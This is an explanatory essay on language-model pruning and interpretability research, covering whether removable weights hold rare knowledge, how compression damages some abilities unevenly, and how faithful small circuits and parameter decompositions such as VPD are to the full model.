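An informal experiment on OLMo-1B suggests that other weights can take over a super weight's function. Zeroing one of the model's two super weights raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. The experimenter then trained only the weights that write to the same number in the stream as the zeroed weight. After 400 steps, perplexity fell to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in loss, measured in nats. The training spread the correction over tens of other weights rather than restoring the zeroed one. In LLaMA-2-7B, by contrast, *Rethinking the Role of Tensor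 Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored the super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value.

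## Are the removable weights spare, or only rarely needed?

A language model can often lose half its weights with only a modest rise in average loss. The average doesn't show whether those weights did nothing or did something the test text rarely required. There are four main explanations, and each implies a different result when many such weights are removed together.

Training may never have given the removable weights a function, in which case deleting all of them at once would change no prediction on any text. Or they may duplicate what other weights do, so that deleting them does harm only when every copy is removed. Gong and colleagues found this pattern when they removed GPT-2-small's name-mover heads together with their backups.

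The weights may also hold rarely needed knowledge. A weight that helps the model recall the mayor of one small town has no effect on its predictions for most text, so deleting it barely changes the average loss but ruins a few predictions. Finally, the weights may only produce interference between overlapping features, in which case deleting them should do nothing or help slightly.

These explanations can all be true of one model. A single weight could even help store a rare fact and slightly disturb predictions elsewhere.

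Another possibility is that each removed weight contributed a little to nearly every prediction. Deleting millions of such weights would act like noise, shifting all the logits slightly, but it would still damage some predictions more than others. If the noise changes the gap between the top two tokens' logits by 0.5, a token that leads by 5 stays ahead, while one that leads by 0.2 may not. The top token usually has a small lead on hard questions, so a pruned model could fail on those first even if the deleted weights had no special connection with them. This makes it hard to tell whether pruning added noise or removed rarely needed knowledge.

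### What an average can hide

Suppose pruning raises the average loss over 1,000 tokens by 0.01 nats, or 10 nats in total. Perplexity rises by 1% however that increase is distributed among the tokens. If the increase is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by 1%, for example from 0.60 to 0.594. If it is all on one token, that token's probability falls about 22,000-fold, from 0.60 to 0.00003.

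Felicio measured how evenly compression changes a model's predictions across tokens, by dividing the average √KL by the square root of the average KL. The ratio is 1 if every token has the same KL. If a share f of the tokens has equal KL and the rest have none, the ratio is √f, which is 0.03 for one token in 1,000. The typical ratio was 0.38 on solutions to school mathematics problems and 0.75 on Wikipedia text, as if the change were spread equally over 14% and 56% of the tokens, with none elsewhere. These figures cover both pruned models and quantized ones, which store each weight with fewer digits.

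The damage is therefore uneven, but far from concentrated on one token in 1,000. Noise would also produce some of this unevenness, because the model predicts most tokens in the mathematics solutions with near certainty, and noise barely changes those predictions. Felicio also found that, for a given KL, pruning and other kinds of compression changed the gap between the two leading tokens 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as random noise in the weights did. Much of the damage from pruning on ordinary text therefore resembles noise. Pruning could still remove rare knowledge without affecting these averages.

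The amount that pruning changes a model's predictions also doesn't show how much it affects accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same average KL divergence from the original on school mathematics, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same share of changed top tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

### Answers that change while the score stays level

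A compressed model can also keep the same test score while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* calls each change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a "flip". When the researchers pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda or dropped its last layers, accuracy on the MMLU exam barely changed at first, but flips rose steadily as they removed more. In tests of six quantization methods, accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

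Many wrong answers become right because models choose wrong answers by smaller margins than right ones. When Llama-2-70B answered MMLU questions correctly, its chosen option led the next one by 0.758 in probability on average, compared with 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantizing it to 4 bits per weight changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 30 of its right answers and about 53 of its wrong ones. If about half of those 53 changes give the correct option, the model loses 30 right answers and gains 26. Accuracy falls by 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

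If pruning changes any of a model's answers, the removed weights were not all unused, because deleting unused weights would change no answers. But we can't tell from the changed answers what those weights did, because noise would also change the least certain answers first.

### Early evidence of uneven damage

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined this question in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.68% to 72.60%. But in 637 of the 1,000 image classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change.

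The number of affected classes was 68 at 30% sparsity and 170 at 50%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would qualify by chance, so the result at 30% is weak evidence, but the results at higher sparsity are much too large to be due to chance. Among the affected classes, the average drop in performance was far larger than the average gain, so a small group of classes accounted for most of the drop.

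Hooker and colleagues then looked for images on which the most common answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones. Comparing groups removes much of the randomness of any single network. At 90% sparsity, the answers differed on about 10% of the test images. The unpruned networks correctly classified 39.81% of a sample of these images, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set.

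People who inspected such images judged that 43.55% required a fine distinction, such as that between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. They also judged that 20.05% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 8.90% of other images. Many of the changed answers were therefore on borderline or mislabelled images, where a small disturbance could easily change the answer. The networks also continued to train as they lost weights, so the experiment shows what a sparser network learns less well, not what the deleted weights had been doing.

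In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) measured separately how pruning affects a model's recall of facts and its use of information in the prompt. They pruned two OPT and two LLaMA models, each with 13 to 33 billion weights, using SparseGPT, and did not retrain them. The table shows how far they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

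| Task | Highest tolerable sparsity |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, from memory | 30% |
| Web search questions, from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a text containing the answer | 50% |
| Search questions, with a text containing the answer | 60% |
| Questions whose text gives a made-up answer to repeat | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | 60% |

The model tolerated 30% sparsity when it had to recall the answers to trivia questions, and 50% when it was given a text containing them. Both versions require the model to understand a question and write an answer, so pruning damaged recall before it damaged those shared abilities. This fits the idea that the removed weights held knowledge, but seeing the answer also makes the model more certain of it, which would protect the answer from the noise pruning adds.

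Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared unpruned models trained at different sizes. The smaller models recalled fewer facts than the larger ones but used information in the prompt almost as well. The number of weights therefore limits recall more than it limits the use of a prompt, as expected if storing facts uses up a model's capacity.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argue that small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. They made tasks harder in steps, by supplying fewer worked examples or adding answer options, and found that pruning did more relative damage at each step. Removing the smallest 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights lowered its MMLU score when the prompt contained no worked examples, but not when it contained five.

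The trend for answer options may partly reflect the damage measure, which divides the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. This measure doesn't account for guessing, which scores 50% with two options and 25% with four. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four. If pruning destroys everything it knows, the relative drop is 29% with two options and 50% with four, even though the same knowledge was lost. The results for prompts with fewer examples avoid this problem, but they are still open to the objection that noise harms less certain answers first.

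Yin and colleagues also report that further training on a difficult task did not undo the damage. This suggests that the deleted weights did not merely duplicate the remaining ones, since the remaining weights could not easily take over their function.

### Knowledge and rare languages

Newer models also lose knowledge early. Mozaffari and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B after Wanda had removed half its weights. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, accuracy fell from 63.57% to 47.79%. On PIQA, which has two-option questions about physical common sense, it fell only from 80.09% to 75.68%. The model kept 59% of its original lead over guessing on MMLU and 85% on PIQA, so the number of options does not fully explain the difference.

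Pruning can reduce a model's accuracy far more in rare languages than in English. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda and asked it 200 questions in each of nine languages. Accuracy on open questions, where the model writes its own answer, fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. An average over mostly English text would hardly show the loss in Swahili.

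A pruned model that can no longer answer a question may still contain the knowledge. Wen and colleagues selected questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model still chose the right option but could no longer write the answer for 39% of the questions in Swahili, 50% in Bengali and 12% in English. Guessing among four options could produce some of these cases, but probably not most, because average multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%.

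In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth after pruning. Wen and colleagues also let the model write ten answers to each question, with some randomness, and counted the question as answered if any of the ten was right. The intact model scored 57.0% and the pruned one 56.3% by this measure, compared with 46.9% and 37.8% when only the most probable answer counted. In Swahili, adding one example question and answer to the prompt reduced the gap between the two models from 23.5 points to 5.5.

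Most of these answers had narrowly ranked below another answer rather than disappeared, which suggests that pruning added noise more than it erased facts. This explanation fits some languages less well. Ten random attempts recovered the answer to 59% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Smaller Qwen models were also more likely to lose the ability to choose the right option.

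Rare languages may suffer because of the calibration text. Weights needed for Lithuanian can look unimportant on English text, just as weights needed for computer code can look unimportant on web pages. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that the same can happen when whole experts are removed. Such weights are rarely needed only in the sense that the model rarely needs them for the calibration text.

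Pruning a model for a particular purpose can preserve abilities that general pruning destroys. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) describes a method that prunes a model for one language and task. Llama3-8B pruned this way averaged 30.1 on mathematics problems in German, Chinese and Thai, while models pruned by the other methods often scored close to zero. Those methods had deleted some weights needed for multilingual mathematics.

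### Long answers

Pruned models often do badly on problems that need long reasoning, but this could be because small errors add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer succeeds about 90% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. A weak score on long problems therefore doesn't show that pruning removed the weights responsible for reasoning.

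In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used SparseGPT to prune a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, then gave it math problems that the intact model had solved.

| Result on previously solved problems | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
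| No answer within 16,384 tokens | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional failures came from responses the model didn't finish. At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the unfinished responses contained the correct answer, typically about 13% of the way through, but the model kept writing, often repeating itself. Giving a model four times as many tokens let it finish more responses but produced at most three more correct answers in any setting.

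Nguyen and colleagues also fed the intact model's reasoning to the pruned model. Where the intact model had stopped, the model at 60% sparsity still gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 92.4%, but at 70% sparsity this fell to 4.0%. The model at 60% sparsity could therefore still identify the end of a finished solution, but it seldom reached one by itself. On a set of harder problems, it had a 32.7% chance of following one repetitive paragraph with another, compared with 2.9% for the intact model.

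Adding a fixed vector to the pruned model's residual stream, without changing its weights, made the model stop more often and improved its accuracy. Much of its mathematical ability must therefore have survived at 60% sparsity, despite its low score on the ordinary test.

Which ability fails first can also depend on how much one removes. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B with fewer than the usual eight experts per token. With six experts, the model kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions and a larger share on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge but only 13.5% on mathematics and code. The paper attributes this larger drop to errors that compound over long solutions. The knowledge tests also let the model choose among short answers, so guessing may account for part of the 60.4%.

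### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

In the experiments so far, researchers removed weights because they had small scores, then looked for what the model had lost. Merullo and colleagues instead set out to remove memorised text by editing the flattest directions in OLMo-2.

Curvature is again the average squared slope of the loss, so a direction used on very few tokens looks flat. Suppose changing the weights in one direction affects only one token in 10,000, with a squared slope of 100 there. The average is 0.01. A direction with a squared slope of 1 on every token has an average of 1, so the first direction looks a hundred times flatter, although it matters a hundred times more on the token it affects. Directions that each serve one memorised passage should therefore be among the flattest.

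To estimate curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B. For each matrix, they found the main directions in which its inputs vary and the main directions in which the loss responds to its outputs. Pairing an input direction with an output direction gives a rank-one piece of the matrix, and multiplying the strengths of the two directions gives that piece's estimated curvature. They then deleted the pieces with the lowest estimated curvature from the gate and W_in matrices of layers 23 to 25.

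Before the edit, the model could reproduce the next 48 tokens exactly for 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data. Afterwards, it could do so for 3.4%. Some of its other abilities survived much better than others.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, from memory | 74–86% |
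| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The recitation test exaggerates the damage, because one wrong token is enough to fail. If the model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, it would complete all 48 only 3% of the time. A second test required only the last eight tokens of famous quotations, and the edited model completed 16.1% of them. That corresponds to a chance of about 80% per token, down from near certainty. The average loss on other text rose by only 0.18 nats, so the edit evidently harmed the model's predictions far more on memorised text than on other text.

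Noise and difficulty can't easily explain the differences between tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the intact model scored 23.4% in mathematics and 26.1% in computer science, so both subjects were hard for it. After the edit, mathematics fell to 15.8% and computer science stayed at 26.3%. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

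Merullo and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed by only a few points. They ranked the facts by an indirect measure of frequency from a model with different training data, so the trend is approximate.

These results are the strongest evidence here that some removable parts of a model serve specific, seldom-needed purposes, but they don't show that the flat directions are a separate store of memories. In the MLP input at layer 22, the flatter half of the directions responded only 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. A different edit, which deleted the weakest directions in a single layer without using curvature, also reduced recitation to 3.0% at a similar perplexity. The flat directions used in arithmetic might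 carry out precise calculations instead of storing memorised sums.

### Can a full model use few weights at a time?

Two studies have estimated how much information a language model's weights can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts and estimated about 2 bits per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits per weight. At these rates, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 2 to 3.6 gigabytes.

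These are estimates of the most a model can hold. How much a particular model has stored depends on its training, so the estimates don't rule out unused capacity. But even a full model might use only a small fraction of its weights at a time.

Suppose a billion weights store a million facts, with a separate group of 1,000 weights for each. Recalling one fact uses only a millionth of the weights, but none of them is spare. Deleting half of the groups would destroy 500,000 facts. If predicting a 100,000-token text requires 100 of the facts, the deletion would worsen the predictions of about 50 tokens. If the loss on each of those tokens rose by 5 nats, the average loss over the text would rise by 0.0025 nats, which few pruning experiments would detect.

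Facts in real models probably share weights, so deleting some weights would weaken many facts slightly instead of destroying a few. A correct answer might then drop from the model's first choice to its third, as often happened in Wen and colleagues' tests. Sharing also makes the difference between noise and lost knowledge less sharp, because a small error in shared weights is also a small loss of every fact they store.

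### When removal improves a model

If some weights only interfere, removing them should sometimes make a model better. Merullo and colleagues found a clear case in an image classifier they trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The network could fit those labels only by memorising them. After they deleted flat directions from two layers, the share of these images to which the network gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

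The network had used the deleted directions to reproduce its training labels. They hurt its performance on new images because those labels were wrong. A language model's memorised text and facts are often correct, so the same kind of edit can lower its scores.

*The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes LASER, a method that splits a language model's weight matrix into rank-one pieces and keeps only the strongest. On one set of questions about facts, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from about 13% to 24%. The gains were largest for facts that were rare in the training data. With only the weaker pieces, the model often produced common words or wrong answers of the right type.

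This result counts against the view that a matrix's weak directions mainly hold rare knowledge. GPT-J had evidently stored some rare facts in a form that survived the cut, while the weak directions had pushed it toward other answers. But Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix, layer and amount to remove for each task, and similar cuts elsewhere, especially in early layers, often lowered accuracy. The improvement therefore shows that some weak directions interfere with some answers, but it doesn't show that most of them are useless. Merullo and colleagues also warn that such cuts can make a model drop small words or write incoherently, which a test of short answers would miss.

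## Does a small set of weights that reproduces a prediction explain it?

Most of the experiments so far removed some parts of a model. To explain a particular prediction, researchers often remove all but a few parts and check whether the model still makes the prediction. Even if it does, the remaining parts may not faithfully explain the prediction. An explanation is faithful only if it describes the computation the full model performs, and they can produce the same output in a different way.

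### Two tests

A set of parts passes the keep-only test if the model still makes its original prediction when every part outside the set is removed. It passes the any-subset test if the model makes that prediction no matter which of the outside parts are removed.

The keep-only and any-subset tests can give different results when two parts cancel out. Suppose only two tokens are plausible. Part K gives the correct token a lead of 2 logits, part A raises the lead by 4, and part B lowers it by 4. The intact model therefore has a lead of 2 and gives the correct token a probability of 0.88. K alone gives the same result, so it passes the keep-only test, and A and B appear to have no effect. But removing only A changes the lead to −2 and lowers the probability to 0.12, so the prediction depends on A when B is present. The any-subset test detects this dependence because it includes the case where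 only A is removed. The set must contain all three parts to keep the probability at 0.88 in every case.

Removing K from the intact model doesn't reveal the problem either. The lead falls to 0, so K looks both necessary and sufficient.

The hidden dependence matters when someone combines explanations. Suppose K and B, without A, reproduce the model's prediction on another text. It would be wrong to conclude that K and B are enough for both texts, because they give the wrong token on the first. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) insist on the any-subset test largely because they want explanations of single predictions to add up to an explanation of the whole model.

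Searching for a small set makes the keep-only test even less reliable. Suppose 60 parts each raise the correct token's lead by 1 logit and 58 each lower it by 1. The intact model has a lead of 2, but keeping only five of the helpful parts, any five, gives a lead of 5, which raises the token's probability from 0.88 to 0.993. A search that favors small sets and confident answers will find sets like this, which give the correct token a higher probability than the full model does because they leave out all the parts that lower its lead.

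Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that scores for how well a small part of a model replicates the whole depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to remove the rest.

Nobody can run the any-subset test in full, since 1,000 outside parts have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Researchers can try some at random, but a random sample may miss the harmful ones. Suppose 500 outside parts each raise the lead by 0.01 and 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing a random half typically changes the lead by 0.16, while removing the 500 that raise it lowers it by 5. A program can look for such combinations through adversarial masking, which repeatedly adjusts the selection in whichever direction does more damage.

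### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues built the any-subset test into a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits a model's weight matrices into pieces and learns, during the same training, which pieces the model needs for each token.

The pieces are parameter subcomponents. Each one measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that amount. A matrix W is the sum of its pieces and a small remainder Δ:

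W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here V₁ is the direction the first piece reads, and U₁ is the vector it writes. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

A matrix can be written as a sum of pieces in many ways. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that writes the average of the numbers in both places and a piece that writes half their difference in the first place and the negative of that in the second. When the input is (1, 0), only one piece of the first split has a nonzero output, while both pieces of the second do. VPD looks for a split in which each token needs as few pieces as possible.

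A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. The training program must keep a piece whole if its importance is 1. It may shrink a piece with an importance of 0.3 to as little as 30% of its size, and a piece with an importance of 0 all the way to nothing. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The program chooses some of the sizes at random and others by adversarial search. It then adjusts the pieces and the importance network, but never the model itself, to reduce a weighted sum of five terms.

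| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most damaging masks found |
| Importance | High importance values, summed over all pieces |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | A large remainder |

Marking a piece as unimportant lowers the importance term, but it can raise the reconstruction terms because the adversarial search can then remove that piece too.

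The frequency term discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece does one job on 100 tokens and another job on 100 other tokens, with an importance of 1 each time. Splitting the jobs between two pieces doesn't change the importance term, because the values still add up to 200. The frequency term multiplies each piece's total by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that total. This gives 1,530 for the single piece and 1,332 for the two specialised pieces combined, so training favours splitting the jobs.

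One reason to split a model's own weights is that other methods explain a substitute for them. A transcoder, for example, may produce the same output as the MLP it replaces through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders on a small logical model whose computation was known. The transcoders could turn a computation with many steps into a sum of single-step ones. Every combination of VPD's pieces is still a set of weights for the original architecture, but this alone doesn't ensure that the pieces match the model's computation.

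### How many pieces a token needs

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They left out the embeddings and split the other 24 matrices, about 28 million weights in total, into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At an average token position, 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero. The last layer had the most, with 92, and the second layer had the fewest, with 19.

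Each piece of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and each piece of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 205 pieces therefore have between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers in total, 1% to 3% as many as the matrices they came from.

This small number is not impressive by itself, because a matrix needs only one direction for any single input. Twenty-four pieces made for one token would therefore reproduce the entire computation at its position. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every text has its own made-up component. Each component passes the keep-only test on its text, but together they are only a lookup table, and we learn nothing about the model from them. They fail the any-subset test, because leaving in the components for other texts would spoil the output.

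The count of 205 is more informative because the pieces come from the same set of 9,972 for every token. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the process with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use did not grow. Larger transcoders, however, used more features, splitting general ones into narrower ones.

The next table shows how well the selected pieces predict text. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

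| Pieces in use (without the remainder) | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All pieces, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 or so important pieces raises perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9, about where it was after an eighth of the model's training. The pieces marked as unimportant must therefore affect the model's predictions. Even leaving them in at random strengths, instead of removing them, lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84.

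### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out which pieces produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for new importance values that would make "her" probable using as few pieces as possible. They ran one search with only the keep-only test and another that also had to succeed under random and adversarial masks.

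| Probability of "her" | Set from the keep-only search | Set from the adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 6 | 150 |
| All other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others randomly masked | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others adversarially masked | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces look like a neat explanation. Four carry information from the word "princess". Two of these are in the first layer's MLP, and one of them responds to female names, among other things. The other two are in the last layer's attention, which moves the information to the position of "lost". The remaining two pieces, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

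These pieces affect the full model's predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the two in the last layer's attention, the top prediction changed to "his". The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", a prompt that wasn't used in the search. But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words, a weakness that random masks didn't reveal.

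The other 144 pieces don't necessarily carry information about gender. For "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, the adversarial search found 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces for the princess, 95 also appear in this set at the same positions, so most of the princess's set is machinery that both sentences need. The keep-only search again found six pieces, and when Bushnaq and colleagues used these six on the princess prompt, the model predicted "his". The model may default to "his" unless something indicates a woman.

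The 150 pieces still don't fully explain the prediction, because adversarial masking lowers their probability for "her" from 1.000 to 0.443, below the intact model's 0.586.

A second example provides stronger evidence against the keep-only test because it includes an ordinary ablation of the intact model. In a prompt that opens an angle bracket and continues "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the second layer's attention output at "v" lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece set that the adversarial search found for this prediction gives a similar result, 0.021, under adversarial masking. But if everything outside the set is removed instead, the probability stays near 1 without those attention pieces. The keep-only test would therefore suggest that the second layer's attention is unnecessary, although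 the intact model can't make the prediction without it.

In a forum post with the same title as the paper, they say findings like these cast some doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks most other methods find. How much doubt is justified depends on how each set was chosen and what other tests it passed. Chang and Bergen found their bigram subnetworks by searching, so the subnetworks could have exploited cancellation, but removing them from the full model also damaged it greatly. Liu and colleagues chose OPT's heads and neurons by the size of their outputs rather than by searching for combinations that gave the right answer, which left less room for this kind of error.

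### Circuits that are small by training

Another approach is to train a model in which small sets are easy to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections. The forum note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that sparse training also avoids interference weights, because a weight of zero can't interfere with anything.

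Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that reached a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 for the correct choice. They replaced the activation of every other part with its average. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

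The circuit for closing a Python string has 12 parts and 9 connections. A string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same one. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

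Removing the circuits' parts from the otherwise intact model severely harmed its performance, so the circuits are necessary for the tasks. As the example with K shows, this test and the keep-only test can together miss a dependence on other parts. A circuit that tells nested lists from flat ones provides a better argument for faithfulness. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that long lists would mislead the model. The full, unpruned model did choose the wrong closing brackets on them, a mistake that was not part of the search for the circuit.

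These results concern models that Gao and colleagues trained to be sparse, and an ordinary model may solve the same tasks differently. The researchers describe preliminary work on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. Sparse models also take a lot of compute to train and run, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

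### A replication and its replies

Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did. Drori then checked whether the sparse models' circuits matched what the full models were doing, and found several mismatches.

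In one deliberately nonsensical task, the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. A sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts for a similar loss. The model is unlikely to have learned the nonsense rule in training, so the search probably created the behaviour by choosing what to remove. Drori also cites earlier work in which a search for masks produced good image classifiers from networks with random weights.

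In the pronoun task, an attention head in the full model attends mainly to the name. The circuit contains no query or key parts, so the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the remaining value parts respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Some parts also change roles. For example, one neuron responds to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

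The clearest mismatch between a circuit and the full model appears on new prompts. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori reports that the full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, which means they were choosing the opposite gender to the second name.

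Part of the problem comes from the rescaling step, which magnifies what the remaining parts add, as it does in self-repair. Suppose 20 parts each push the stream slightly towards the correct token. Two of them could have nearly the same effect as all 20 if rescaling magnified their contribution tenfold. When Drori held the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The resulting circuits did better on sentences with matching genders in one model but worse in a smaller model, so fixing the scale did not solve the problem.

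Gao and colleagues replaced removed activations with averages, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 parts for the pronoun task. The post therefore doesn't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. Drori also limits the conclusion to the search method and doesn't reject training models with sparse weights.

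One commenter on the post had generally found larger circuits with zeros than with averages in their own experiments, but found the changes in the parts' roles convincing. Another, a researcher working on parameter decomposition, had seen similar problems and attributed them to removing sets of important parts whose effects cancel out. The researcher recommended using an adversarial search to choose which parts outside the circuit to remove, which would also avoid the need to fix the scaling factors.

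### How strict should the test be?

VPD itself fails the any-subset test if the adversarial search runs for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues let the search change only the pieces with low importance values, then measured how far the most damaging masks moved the model's output from the original.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
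| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Even the first figure is large, and beyond 160 steps the model does worse than uniform guessing. Giving each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so a value of 25 means that the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The 205 pieces therefore do not reproduce the prediction for every choice of what else is left in. The true worst case may be higher still, because Bushnaq and colleagues describe their search as relatively primitive.

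Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that a good explanation shouldn't have to hold under every possible combination of removals. The 1,000 parts that each change the lead by 0.01 cancel out in the intact model and nearly cancel under random removal, so one could reasonably call them noise. But an adversarial search can remove exactly the 500 that raise the lead, which lowers it by 5. An explanation that had to withstand this search would need to include many or all of these parts, although none of them helps explain how the model made the prediction. The models' overlapping features produce a great deal of such interference.

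One safeguard is to restrict the search. In the reply to Drori, the researcher who works on parameter decomposition described making the search use one removal pattern for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit a different coincidence in each text. The safeguard would still fail for parts A and B if they cancelled throughout the batch, but a coincidence in a single sentence would do little harm.

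The test may also be too strict because it treats every rank-one piece separately. If two pieces always work together, removing only one can cause damage that would never occur if the method treated them as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

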